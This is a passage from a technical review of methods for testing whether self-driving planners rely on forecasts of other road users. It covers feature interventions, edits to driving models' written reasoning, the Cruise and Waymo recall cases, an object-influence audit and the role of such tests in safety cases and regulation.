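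The same features influenced the collision scores much more strongly when the trajectories being scored were likely to hit the car in front. This is the most relevant result for forecasts, because a trajectory leads to a collision only if the other vehicle will be in the way. But the network may simply compare each trajectory with the car's present position. To tell whether it uses a forecast instead, a tester would need cars that are in the same place but will move differently, such as one that is pulling away and one that is about to brake.

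Removing the rear camera's image from the input to the planner iPad didn't change the feature values at all, and the researchers found that the camera had no measurable influence on the output. So iPad can't base its plan on a forecast for a car that is visible only to the rear camera.

Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three of GTRS's features by setting them to zero in every scene. They chose one because it had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two because they were closely correlated with the first. The table gives the results on an extended version of the NAVSIM score, which ranges from 0 to 1, and on some of its parts.

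| | Autoencoder inserted | Three features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |

The original network, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524, so the gain over it was 0.069. Inserting the autoencoder lowered the score to 0.496 because the rebuilt vector is never an exact copy, so 0.496 is the right baseline for the effect of the three features.

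The improvement is substantial, but its cause is uncertain. The vehicle made about 16% less progress, and a planner that drives more cautiously will usually have fewer collisions and leave the road less often. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report what happens when they switch off three random features, or say whether they chose their own three using different scenes from the ones in the final score. Another of their autoencoders, with 1,024 features, raised the score to 0.552 with nothing switched off. Small errors in rebuilding the vector can evidently improve this planner alone, so a higher score doesn't prove that the researchers removed a harmful concept.

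They also don't identify what the three features represent. Switching the features off tests whether the plan depends on them and whether driving improves without them, but there is no correct value to restore. A recovery test would need a feature with a known meaning and its correct value in each scene.

### Causal intervention as a training method

Some papers use "causal intervention" to mean a way of training a network. *CausalVAD*, for example, adjusts VAD's representations during training to remove spurious associations such as the one between intersections and braking.

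The standard calculation behind such methods is Pearl's back-door adjustment, which estimates the effect of an intervention from ordinary observations. If *z* stands for the type of location, and *z* is the only thing that affects both whether the car ahead brakes and whether the ego vehicle brakes, then

P(ego brakes | do(car ahead brakes)) = Σ_z P(ego brakes | car ahead brakes, *z*) P(*z*)

Suppose that when the car ahead brakes, the ego vehicle brakes 90% of the time at intersections and 60% elsewhere. Intersections make up 20% of all scenes but 80% of those in which the car ahead brakes. The ego vehicle's average braking rate in those scenes is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. Weighting each type of location by its share of all scenes instead gives an adjusted rate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. The adjustment removes the part of the association that arises because cars brake so often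 at intersections.

CausalVAD may well respond to other vehicles for better reasons, but a better driving score after training wouldn't prove it, and the paper doesn't test it by changing forecasts in the trained network. A tester could correct the same mistaken forecasts in VAD and CausalVAD and compare how their plans change.

### What each method changes

The table compares these methods with the probe-based correction.

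| Method | What changes | Is it a forecast? | Is the right value known? | How researchers measured the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept correction (Koh and colleagues) | A named concept | Only if the designers include one | Yes, from a person's label | Accuracy of the recomputed answer |
| CW-Net track tests (Kenny and colleagues) | The vehicle's surroundings | No | The true scene is known, but nobody set the concept to match it | Whether the vehicle stopped, and the concept values |
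| Control vectors (Tas and Wagner) | Internal state of a forecasting network | Yes | A recording could supply it | The new forecast, with no planner |
| Turning up a feature (Gagvani and colleagues) | One learned feature | Not known to be | No | Change in the open-loop plan |
| Switching off features (Motzkus and Bernhard) | Three learned features | Not known to be | No | NAVSIM score |
| Causal training (*CausalVAD*) | Representations during training | Not specifically | No | Performance of the trained network |
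| Probe-based correction (Jeon and colleagues) | One surrounding vehicle's vector | Yes | Yes, from the recording | The decoded plan |

A sparse autoencoder could support a recovery test if one of its features encoded a forecast. To find one, a tester could collect pairs of scenes in which another car starts with the same position, speed and heading but cuts in during only one of them. A forecast feature's value should differ between the two scenes before the car starts to move across, while the value of a feature for "car ahead" should not. The tester would then take scenes in which the network missed a cut-in and set the feature to the value it usually has when the network anticipates one. The effect would be compared with that of equally large changes to other features.

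The feature might still encode a visible clue to the cut-in, such as an indicator light, instead of the forecast. To tell them apart, the tester would need cut-ins with several different clues and a feature that responds to all of them. Both autoencoder studies used networks that combine the whole scene into one vector, or into one vector per candidate trajectory. A feature in such a network could mean "some car will cut in" without identifying the car. Correcting the forecast for a particular car would therefore be easier in a network that keeps a separate vector for each vehicle.

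## Changing the written reasoning of driving models that use language

Some driving models write out their forecasts. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and text, such as a route instruction, and produces driving actions, often after writing a few sentences about the scene. For the cut-in, it might write "The car on the left is moving into our lane, so slow down" and then output a trajectory. A tester can read and change this forecast without training a probe, then have the model produce a trajectory from the altered text.

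### How the text reaches the trajectory

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models, which connect text and trajectory in three ways:

- AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its trajectory in one sequence. The trajectory is a series of codes for physical movements, and the model chooses each code using everything earlier in the sequence, including the reasoning.
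- Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, both from NVIDIA, write a single sentence that gives an action and its cause. A separate network, which takes its input from the language model, then generates the trajectory.
- ORION writes a scene description, an analysis of important objects and a justification for its action. As *VLADriveBench* (2026) explains, the language model then processes the images and all this text together, and a planner generates the trajectory from the resulting internal state.

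In some other models, the text can't affect the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues left out a model called OmniDrive because its planner doesn't use the written reasoning. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual order. Their model outputs its action first and explains it afterwards, so editing the explanation can't change the action.

When the text comes first, the model's output follows the formula

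p(text, trajectory | scene) = p(text | scene) × p(trajectory | text, scene)

Here "scene" covers all the model's inputs. The last factor includes both the scene and the text, so the trajectory may still depend on the scene alone. Training could easily produce this result if the images and the ego vehicle's recent motion already predict the human driver's path well. The text and trajectory would then both derive from the scene, forming a fork. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 130 methods, that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

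In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) define a strict standard they call mechanistic faithfulness, under which the scene may affect the trajectory only through the text. If a tester overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the trajectory must turn right, and the images must not be able to restore lane keeping by another route. This pure chain is a stricter requirement than causal dependence, because the plan also depends on the text in a mixture, where the images influence the plan directly as well. The standard isn't obviously desirable in a car, because a model that met it would act on every mistake it wrote.

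The training text can also weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its plans. Developers often have another AI model write the reasoning after showing it the human driver's future path. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), human raters found that such text was less faithful to the real causes of an action than text written without the path, and that it contained more severe hallucinations. A driving model trained on reasoning written with the path may learn to write plausible justifications that have little to do with how it plans.

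### Models trained without reasoning, images or past motion

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether written reasoning helps by training models with and without it. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan. The full version received camera images and a text listing the ego vehicle's current state, past motion and navigation goal. It learned to write its reasoning and then a trajectory. Other versions lacked one or more of these elements.

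The table gives scores out of 100 and collision rates over three seconds, from tests on 14 types of scene.

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| No reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| No past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| No past motion, current state or navigation goal | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

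Leaving out the reasoning barely changed the scores, but leaving out the text about the ego vehicle lowered them greatly. Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which is that current training methods produce reasoning as a by-product of planning and the reasoning doesn't determine the plan. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded accurate plans and a format that included reasoning, didn't raise the full version's scores.

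The version without images scored as well as the full version, even though, like Ego-MLP on nuScenes, it had no direct information about surrounding vehicles. The evaluation evidently rarely required a response to other traffic, so written reasoning about that traffic had little chance to help. The comparison also has the usual weakness of ablations that involve retraining.

### Replacing the text in a trained model

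Song and colleagues also changed the reasoning of the full version after training. They replaced the driving decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene, kept the images the same and let the model go on to produce a trajectory. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. If the plans had followed the new decisions, the scores should have fallen much further. The rest of the reasoning was unchanged, though, so the plans could still have depended on the scene description. Manalu and colleagues say the study lacks such an intervention, but the current version of the paper includes one.

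In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) made more drastic edits in a single scene, in which the ego vehicle accelerates straight ahead through a green light. They replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives: a pedestrian is approaching the crossing, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. They repeated this while hiding the camera images, the ego vehicle's past motion, or both from the model. The table shows how much the trajectories differed across the five texts in the two driving models, as Chembu and colleagues judged from plots.

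| Inputs available besides the text | Alpamayo-1.5 | OpenREAD |
|---|---|---|
| Images and past motion | No effect | No effect |
| Images | No effect | No effect |
| Past motion | No effect | Some effect |
| Neither | No effect | Clear effect |

Chembu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is "functionally decorative" for these models. For OpenREAD, this holds only when images are available, because its trajectory did respond to the text without them. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory didn't respond even without images or past motion. This could mean that the trajectory ignores the text, or that the edit failed to reach the network that generates the trajectory. The test used a single scene, so it can't show how the models behave in general, and Chembu and colleagues present it only as an existence proof.

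Manalu and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. To check the procedure, they first reinserted each model's own text. *VLADriveBench* describes the same check for ORION, in which the model reproduced its original trajectory exactly.

They then made five kinds of edit. They deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the driving decision in one of three ways: a rewrite by another language model, a fixed negation, or a decision sentence from another scene. Because a model might react to any change of wording, they subtracted its reaction to a paraphrase:

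Δ = *d*(edited, original) − *d*(paraphrased, original)

Here *d* is the average distance between the trajectories the model produces from two texts in the same scene. The table gives the mean Δ in metres. The last column gives the effect of blanking the cameras, which Manalu and colleagues use as a standard of comparison for each model.

| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Cameras blanked |
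|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text giving a different decision. They seem to need some text in the usual place, but its content matters little. This broadly agrees with Song and colleagues' result.

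Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its text moved the trajectory hardly more than paraphrasing it did, but all three changes to the written decision moved the trajectory by about half a metre or more. The model can therefore plan without its text but still responds to what the text says. An experiment that only deleted the reasoning would have missed this.

Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because the largest effect of changing a decision is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since blank images remove the road and all the traffic at once. Comparing each change in the trajectory with the change the new text implies would be more informative. Half a metre may be a full response to "nudge left", but even gentle braking should move the end of the trajectory by several metres. The averages combine edits that require small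 and large movements. They also measure only how far a trajectory moved, so a change in the wrong direction counts as much as one in the right direction.

### Conflicting results

The results for Alpamayo-1.5 seem to conflict, since its trajectories responded to the text in one study but not in the other. One explanation is that a mean over 349 scenes can be well above zero even if the text has no effect in many of them, and Chembu and colleagues may have picked one of those scenes. They also used scenes from nuScenes, whereas Manalu and colleagues used data in the model's native format. Differences in how the two teams inserted the text could also matter. Running both procedures on the same scenes would settle the question.

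Lin and colleagues found a much larger effect in their model, which reasons before it acts. When they replaced its text with an incorrect version and left the images unchanged, its F1 score for choosing a navigation command fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. However, a navigation command is much coarser than a trajectory, and a model could take its command from the text but the detailed shape of its path from other inputs. In that case, measuring only commands would overestimate how far the text controls the driving.

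The decoupling hypothesis therefore fits Song and colleagues' model well and AutoVLA and ORION fairly well, but it isn't true of all driving models that write before they act. Training may explain some of the difference. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 differs from Alpamayo-R1 only in its additional reinforcement learning, and it responds more consistently to changed decisions. Chembu and colleagues note that Alpamayo's training rewards consistency between reasoning and action. But one pair of models is weak evidence, and the extra training had no comparable effect on Song and colleagues' model.

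### When text and trajectory agree or disagree

Text can describe a trajectory accurately without affecting it. Manalu and colleagues checked scenes in which a model's unedited text described a move to the left or right to see whether its trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance.

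AutoVLA's text matches its driving well, but editing the decision in the text changes the driving little. In this respect, AutoVLA behaves much like a fork, in which a common cause produces both the text and the driving. Editing Alpamayo-1.5's text has more effect, even though that text matches the driving poorly.

The Alpamayo result may partly reflect how the test works. The published examples involve small moves within a lane, such as nudging right to pass a stopped truck. On a road that curves left, the trajectory would still end on the left despite the nudge. Measuring sideways movement relative to the lane would avoid this problem.

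Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the ego vehicle's past motion in the model's input, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the planned manoeuvre also reversed, but the written reasoning still supported the original direction. The plan in these cases clearly followed the past motion rather than the reasoning.

Manalu and colleagues changed the images instead, by removing an object named in the model's text as a reason for its action. The new text never treated the removed object as present, but the new trajectory didn't always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left while the trajectory stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. When text and trajectory do change together, the removal test can't show that one caused the other, because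 the altered images could have changed each directly.

Driving can also improve without better text. Foutter and colleagues used 200 samples to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning, and a human annotator judged the text. The later version's trajectories were often more accurate even where its text was unchanged or worse.

### Edits to forecasts and edits to decisions

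Most of these edits changed the ego vehicle's planned action, not the forecast of what another road user would do. Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision, as did Manalu and colleagues in their three changes of content. If a tester changes a model's written "slow down" to "accelerate" and the trajectory changes in response, this shows that the trajectory follows a written instruction, but not that the model can work out from a forecast that it needs to slow down.

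Some edits changed both the description of the scene and the driving instruction. One of Manalu and colleagues' examples replaces a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian in a crossing with one that says the path is clear and the vehicle should continue at its current speed. If the model then plans a faster trajectory, it could be responding to the pedestrian's removal from the text or to the new instruction, and their results don't separate the two. The pedestrian is also more a present obstacle than a forecast.

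Only one of the five texts in Chembu and colleagues' test describes another road user's motion. It says a pedestrian is approaching the crossing, and it had no visible effect on either driving model while images were available. This is the only result in these studies that specifically concerns a written forecast, and it comes from one scene in which the forecast was false.

A cleaner edit would change only the forecast, for instance from "the car on the left will stay in its lane" to "the car on the left will cut in". The tester could then do one of two things with the rest of the text:

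- Delete everything after the forecast and let the model write a new decision before it produces the trajectory. This measures the forecast's total effect, including any effect through the decision.
- Keep the original decision, such as "keep speed". This measures only the effect that the forecast has on the trajectory directly.

If the trajectory changes only in the first case, the model uses the forecast to make a decision and then follows that decision. If the written decision changes but the trajectory doesn't, the forecast affects the rest of the text but not the driving.

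### Text that contradicts the cameras

An unchanged trajectory may not mean that the reasoning is useless. In Chembu and colleagues' scene, the inserted text says that the light is red while the images show a green one. A well-designed model would give more weight to its cameras, since a false sentence shouldn't make a car brake hard at a green light.

A model's plans could depend on its text without a test detecting it. Suppose a model treats the sentence "the car will cut in" as evidence that multiplies the odds of a cut-in by four. If the images favour "stays in its lane" by 99 to 1, the sentence raises the probability of a cut-in from 1% to about 4%, and the model sensibly keeps its speed. If the images favour neither outcome, the same sentence raises the probability from 50% to 80%, and the model should slow down. Changing the text would therefore reveal the dependence only in the second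 case. OpenREAD's behaviour fits this account, because its trajectories began to follow the text when the images were missing.

The reply doesn't explain everything. Alpamayo-1.5 didn't respond to the text in that scene even when it had no images to contradict it. In Song and colleagues' model, replacing the images with a contradictory scene changed the scores as little as replacing the decision did, so the images are unlikely to have overridden the text, although the ego vehicle's past motion may have. Camera images also can't contradict an instruction to turn left at an open junction, even if the instruction conflicts with the route.

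Still, the objection is strong enough that inserting false text is a poor way to show that a model ignores its reasoning. Inserting true text would be better.

### Correcting a real mistake in the text

To run a recovery test on written reasoning, the tester would look for scenes in which the model wrote a mistaken forecast and then planned badly. Suppose the model wrote that the car on the left would stay in its lane and planned to keep its own speed, but the car cut in and the plan would have led to a collision. The tester replaces the forecast with the correct one and checks whether the new trajectory slows down in time. Jeon and colleagues' recovery tests did this with internal vectors instead of text.

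The corrected sentence matches what the images show, so the objection about contradictory text doesn't apply here. The correction may conflict with the model's mistaken reading of the images, but a model that keeps its speed for that reason has a fault that the test should reveal. The tester should use only scenes in which a person could already see the car beginning to drift when the model made its plan. Otherwise, the correction adds information from the future that the cameras couldn't have provided.

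The following edits would separate the effect of the correction from other effects. In every row but the last, the model writes a new decision after the edited sentence.

| Sentence about the car on the left | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The model's original sentence | Check that the procedure doesn't change the trajectory |
| The same mistaken forecast in different words | Measure the response to wording |
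| "It will cut in" | Main test |
| "It will turn off to the left" | Check that the content of the forecast matters |
| "It will cut in", with the original decision kept | Measure the forecast's direct effect |

Because a language model can write different text each time it runs, the tester could run it on the scene many times, choose a run that forecast the cut-in correctly, and use the sentence from that run as the replacement. The sentence would be in the model's usual style, so if the model didn't respond to the correction, unfamiliar wording would be a less likely explanation.

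None of these studies of driving models corrected a mistaken written forecast. The closest design is in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a study of a robot that follows spoken or written instructions.

Its researchers corrupted the robot's instruction but inserted a correct chain of reasoning. They preregistered a prediction that the correct reasoning would recover nearly all of the lost performance. They also stated that they would consider a causal role for the reasoning refuted if, on one set of tasks, the robot did no better than with both the instruction and the reasoning corrupted.

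*Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) comes closer in content, although its model reasons in internal vectors that represent how the scene will develop, not in words. When the researchers replaced the model's predictions with true futures, trajectory errors fell sharply in nearly all types of scene. With reinforcement learning, the true futures helped even more in difficult cases such as cut-ins. Better forecasts can evidently improve this model's plans, but some of the gain may come from hints in the recorded futures about the human driver's path.

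## Use in finding faults and in arguing that a vehicle is safe

When a vehicle crashes in simulation, its developers need to know which part of the system to repair. A recovery test narrows this down by showing whether the plan would have been better if the forecast had been right.

### Diagnosis by outcome

The engineer compares the forecast with what the other vehicle did and judges whether the plan was safe. If the forecast was wrong and the plan was unsafe, the engineer corrects the forecast and runs the planner again.

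| Forecast | Plan | Plan after the correction | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Bad | Improves | Prediction |
| Wrong | Bad | Stays bad | Planning, or the link between forecast and plan |
| Right | Bad | Nothing to correct | Planning |
| Wrong | Good | No failure to repair | A shortcut or a safe margin, so test in rarer scenes |

If correcting a forecast improves the plan, the predictor may be at fault, or the system may have misjudged the other vehicle's position or speed. To find out which, the engineer corrects the other vehicle's current position and speed and has the model forecast again. If the new forecast is right, the fault to repair is in perception.

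Before collecting data or training anything, an engineer can also use the test to estimate how much a better predictor would help. In the invented indicator-light model, a predictor that noticed the drift of an unsignalled car would fix the chain completely and the mixture by two thirds, but do nothing for the fork. The estimate holds only if the planner stays the same, and retraining an end-to-end network usually changes the planner too.

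If the plan is still bad after the forecast is corrected, the engineer should first check that the edit replaced the forecast. If the planner chooses among candidate plans, the engineer can then add a safe candidate by hand and keep the corrected forecast. The fault is in generating candidates if the planner picks the new one, and in scoring them if it doesn't. This experiment also works when the original forecast was right.

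When a vehicle plans well despite a wrong forecast, the result is harder to interpret. The vehicle may have kept such a large gap that the mistake didn't matter, or it may have slowed because of a cue such as the indicator light. The engineer can test each explanation by first removing the cue while keeping the gap, then restoring the cue and shrinking the gap. If the plan fails without the cue, it relied on the cue as a shortcut.

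Timing also matters, since the policies Jeon and colleagues tested often registered a collision only in the last second. An engineer can repeat the recovery test, starting the correction later each time, to find the last moment at which it still prevents the crash.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 12 metres behind a bus, both are travelling at 10 metres per second, and the bus brakes to a stop at 3 metres per second squared. The bus travels another 16.7 metres, so the ego vehicle has 28.7 metres to stop. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 8.3 metres, which leaves 20.3 metres, or about two seconds, before it must start to brake. If the test shows that the forecast has to be right within one second, the system loses the other second to delay in the planner or controller. Engineers could then either improve the predictor or reduce that delay.

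### Two recalls over mistaken forecasts

Two American robotaxi companies have recalled software because it mispredicted another vehicle's motion. On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise vehicle in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus that had pulled out of a stop ahead of it, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The software initially detected both sections of the bus, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. When the bus then slowed, the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear section with it, so the vehicle braked too late.

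Cruise traced the fault to a software update released on 12 January, ten weeks before the collision. It updated all its vehicles two days after the collision, and the recall covered 300 of its driving systems.

The other case involved two Waymo vehicles in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo vehicle approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

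Waymo reported that its software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. The recall covered 444 vehicles, which Waymo updated between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. Waymo (2024) stated that it had tested and validated the fix before deploying it.

The filings are good evidence that mistaken forecasts played a part, but they are the companies' own accounts. Cruise wrote that a prediction issue "caused" the collision, while Waymo wrote only that the software may have predicted wrongly and that a collision may result. In both filings, the field for describing the cause contains "NR", for "not reported". When NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, acknowledged Waymo's recall, it asked for an amended report that named and described the components involved.

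Neither filing explains how the new software differs from the old or describes an experiment in which engineers changed a forecast inside the system. Cruise stated that the scenario would not recur after its update. That could be true whether the company improved the forecasts or made the planner more cautious behind long vehicles.

To run a recovery test on the bus collision, an engineer would replay the scene in the old software, replace the forecast with the bus's real deceleration, and check whether the vehicle braked in time. If it did, the planner was able to avoid the bus and the forecast was at fault. The engineer would then correct only the estimated motion of the bus's hidden front section, because Cruise's description suggests that the error started with a mistake about what the bus was doing at that moment.

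One test for Waymo should cover how each of its two vehicles approached the pickup they both hit. The collisions suggest a fault that recurs when the scene recurs, which makes it easier to study than a failure that can't be reproduced.

### CADET, an audit of which road users affect a plan

A recovery test starts from a known mistake. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the carmaker Geely and an affiliated institute, instead looks for road users and objects that affect a trained planner's plan but shouldn't. It does this without changing the planner's weights. When the plan is good but the forecast is wrong, the search may reveal what the plan relies on instead.

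Their method removes one detected object at a time from the planner's internal list and measures how far the plan moves. Dividing by the largest movement in the scene gives an influence *I* between 0 and 1. A separate physical rule estimates how plausible it is that the object should matter:

ρ = *c* × max(π, τ) × ω

Here *c* is the detector's confidence, π measures how far the object overlaps the ego vehicle's path, τ increases as a collision gets closer, and ω is a weight for the type of object, higher for pedestrians. The audit score is essentially *I* × (1 − ρ). The score also has a term for influence that varies between conditions such as sun and rain, but the main tests did not use it. The audit flags an object only if its score is above 0.5 and its ρ is below 0.6.

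Guo and colleagues first tried this on 400 artificial scenes, using a simple planner with two deliberate faults. The planner braked for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. The average mailbox had an influence of 0.84 and a ρ of 0.06, which gives a score of 0.79, so the audit would flag it. The audit found 89% of the faults, and 95% of its flags were correct. Flagging objects by influence alone found 92% of the faults, but only 34% of its flags were correct, because vehicles that the planner should respond to are also influential.

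Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a published camera-based planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. Removing a physically relevant road user changed the plan by 4.6% of its original size on average, compared with 0.5% for an irrelevant one. Removing the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average. They conclude that SparseDrive mostly responds to relevant road users but sometimes relies just as heavily on an irrelevant one.

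The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the second half relies on comparing the largest of dozens of values in each frame with an average. The largest value would be high even if the irrelevant effects were mostly noise. The influence scale adds to the problem by giving some object in every frame an influence of 1, however little it moves the plan. The audit flags that object whenever its ρ is below 0.5. In one of the paper's analyses, only 64 road users across the 81 frames counted as relevant, so at least 17 frames contained none, and a flag in those frames may mean very little.

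Guo and colleagues also propose removing flagged objects while the vehicle drives. On SparseDrive, this raised the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from zero to 0.08%. Their measure of stability improved slightly, from 0.887 to 0.896. They acknowledge that the 0.896 figure is an upper bound, because the measure uses the same physical rule that helps select the objects for removal. To demonstrate this circularity, they removed every object the rule classified as irrelevant, which guaranteed a perfect stability score.

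Removing objects during driving looks dangerous for a planner that forecasts well. The physical rule extrapolates each object's current velocity, so a car that is about to cut in may appear irrelevant until it starts to move across. A planner would be right to slow early for that car, but the audit could flag the car and hide it from the planner. Guo and colleagues found that their audit occasionally flagged slow, distant cut-ins. A real pedestrian whom the detector reported with low confidence would also get a low ρ.

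The method is more promising as an offline search for suspicious cases. Its results still depend on the detector's output, and nobody has tested them in closed-loop driving. Like any deletion test, it can't isolate the forecast's effect on the plan, so an engineer would need to follow up with a forecast edit.

### Recovery tests as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) adds that the argument has to explain how each test result supports the claim of safety, so test results alone aren't sufficient.

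Recovery tests could support claims about why a vehicle drives well. A manufacturer can't test every kind of cut-in, so it has to argue that good behaviour in tested scenes will carry over to others. That argument is stronger if the vehicle slows because it forecasts that the other car will cut in than if it slows because of an indicator light. Driving scores can't distinguish these explanations, but changing the forecast can. A failed test would be evidence that the vehicle's good results may not carry over to untested scenes.

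The tests are also easy to repeat. To catch faults like Cruise's, which came with a software release, a developer could save the scenes from past collisions and rerun the forecast corrections on every new version.

But a recovery rate can't be used to estimate how often a vehicle will fail on the road. Jeon and colleagues' 34 corrections came from selected scenes, and they don't reveal how often such scenes occur. Edited recordings, however many there are, can't replace crash-free driving as evidence of a low crash rate. If crashes are independent, it takes about 30 million crash-free miles to show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once per 10 million miles.

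A high recovery rate doesn't show that one planner is safer than another. Suppose two planners face 1,000 cut-ins and use a predictor that misses 200 of them. Planner A relies entirely on the forecast and fails in all 200. Planner B also slows when a car gets very close to the lane marking, so it fails in only 100. If correcting the forecast prevents every failure, both planners have a recovery rate of 100%, although A fails twice as often.

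The example also shows why depending on a forecast can be harmful. Cruise said its vehicle braked too late because the software relied on a wrong forecast rather than on the visible rear of a slowing bus. A planner that gave the forecast less weight might have avoided the collision. Jeon and colleagues found that some plans were good despite imperfect forecasts, and some of those plans may likewise have left room for forecast errors.

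A safety case should therefore not treat more dependence as better. It could reasonably require the planner to depend more on forecasts of danger than on reassuring ones. If the tester replaces "stays in its lane" with "cuts in", the vehicle should become more cautious. If the tester replaces "cuts in" with "stays in its lane" when the other car is already crossing the marking, the vehicle should not speed up. A planner that passes both tests uses forecasts of danger without letting a reassuring forecast override what its sensors detect. It will also sometimes brake unnecessarily, which the developer would have to measure separately.

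### What standards and regulations require

Existing standards require developers to analyse how an error inside an AI system could lead to a hazard. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, examined four documents: ISO 26262, on faults in vehicle electronics; ISO 21448, on hazards that arise without a malfunction; ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles; and AMLAS, a guide to arguing that machine-learning components are safe. The researchers work at NVIDIA, which develops driving systems.

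ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain in which a condition triggers a weakness, the weakness produces an error in an AI component, and the error spreads through the system. It requires a safety analysis to identify such errors and weaknesses, and lists counterfactual analysis and causal Bayesian networks among the possible techniques. A mistaken forecast that leads to a bad plan fits this description well. A recovery test would measure the link from forecast to plan, but wouldn't identify the condition that triggered the mistake.

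Priyadershi and colleagues go further, proposing that some of the required evidence must come from causal methods. They derived 19 criteria from the four documents and scored six types of explanation method on whether their output has the form the criteria require. For identifying hazards, a causal model scored 8 out of 8, and the best non-causal method scored 3. Causal methods also led clearly in investigating incidents and managing training data, but not in the other four stages of development.

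The researchers interpret the standards' requirements for causal evidence as requirements to estimate the effects of interventions, and acknowledge that other interpretations would favour no particular method. Their scores also don't measure whether an explanation is correct, so a causal model with the wrong links would still get the maximum score.

In their own trial, the researchers altered 1,996 driving clips in seven ways, such as adding fog or changing the brightness. Comparing the altered clips with the originals showed that all seven changes affected the trajectory, but the causal model they fitted included a causal path for only three. The researchers also note that two recent surveys of explanation methods for driving included neither causal models nor causal tracing, which is the closest of the six types to a recovery test. These methods are therefore far from established practice,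 even in research.

New international rules take a similarly open approach to evidence. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international one. The forum also adopted a matching global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document a safety case, and monitor vehicles after deployment.

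According to a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on these processes than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. A manufacturer could therefore include recovery tests in its safety case, but the summary does not list them as a duty. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on suitable evidence, with a revised version due in September 2026.

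### Waymo's checks on intermediate outputs

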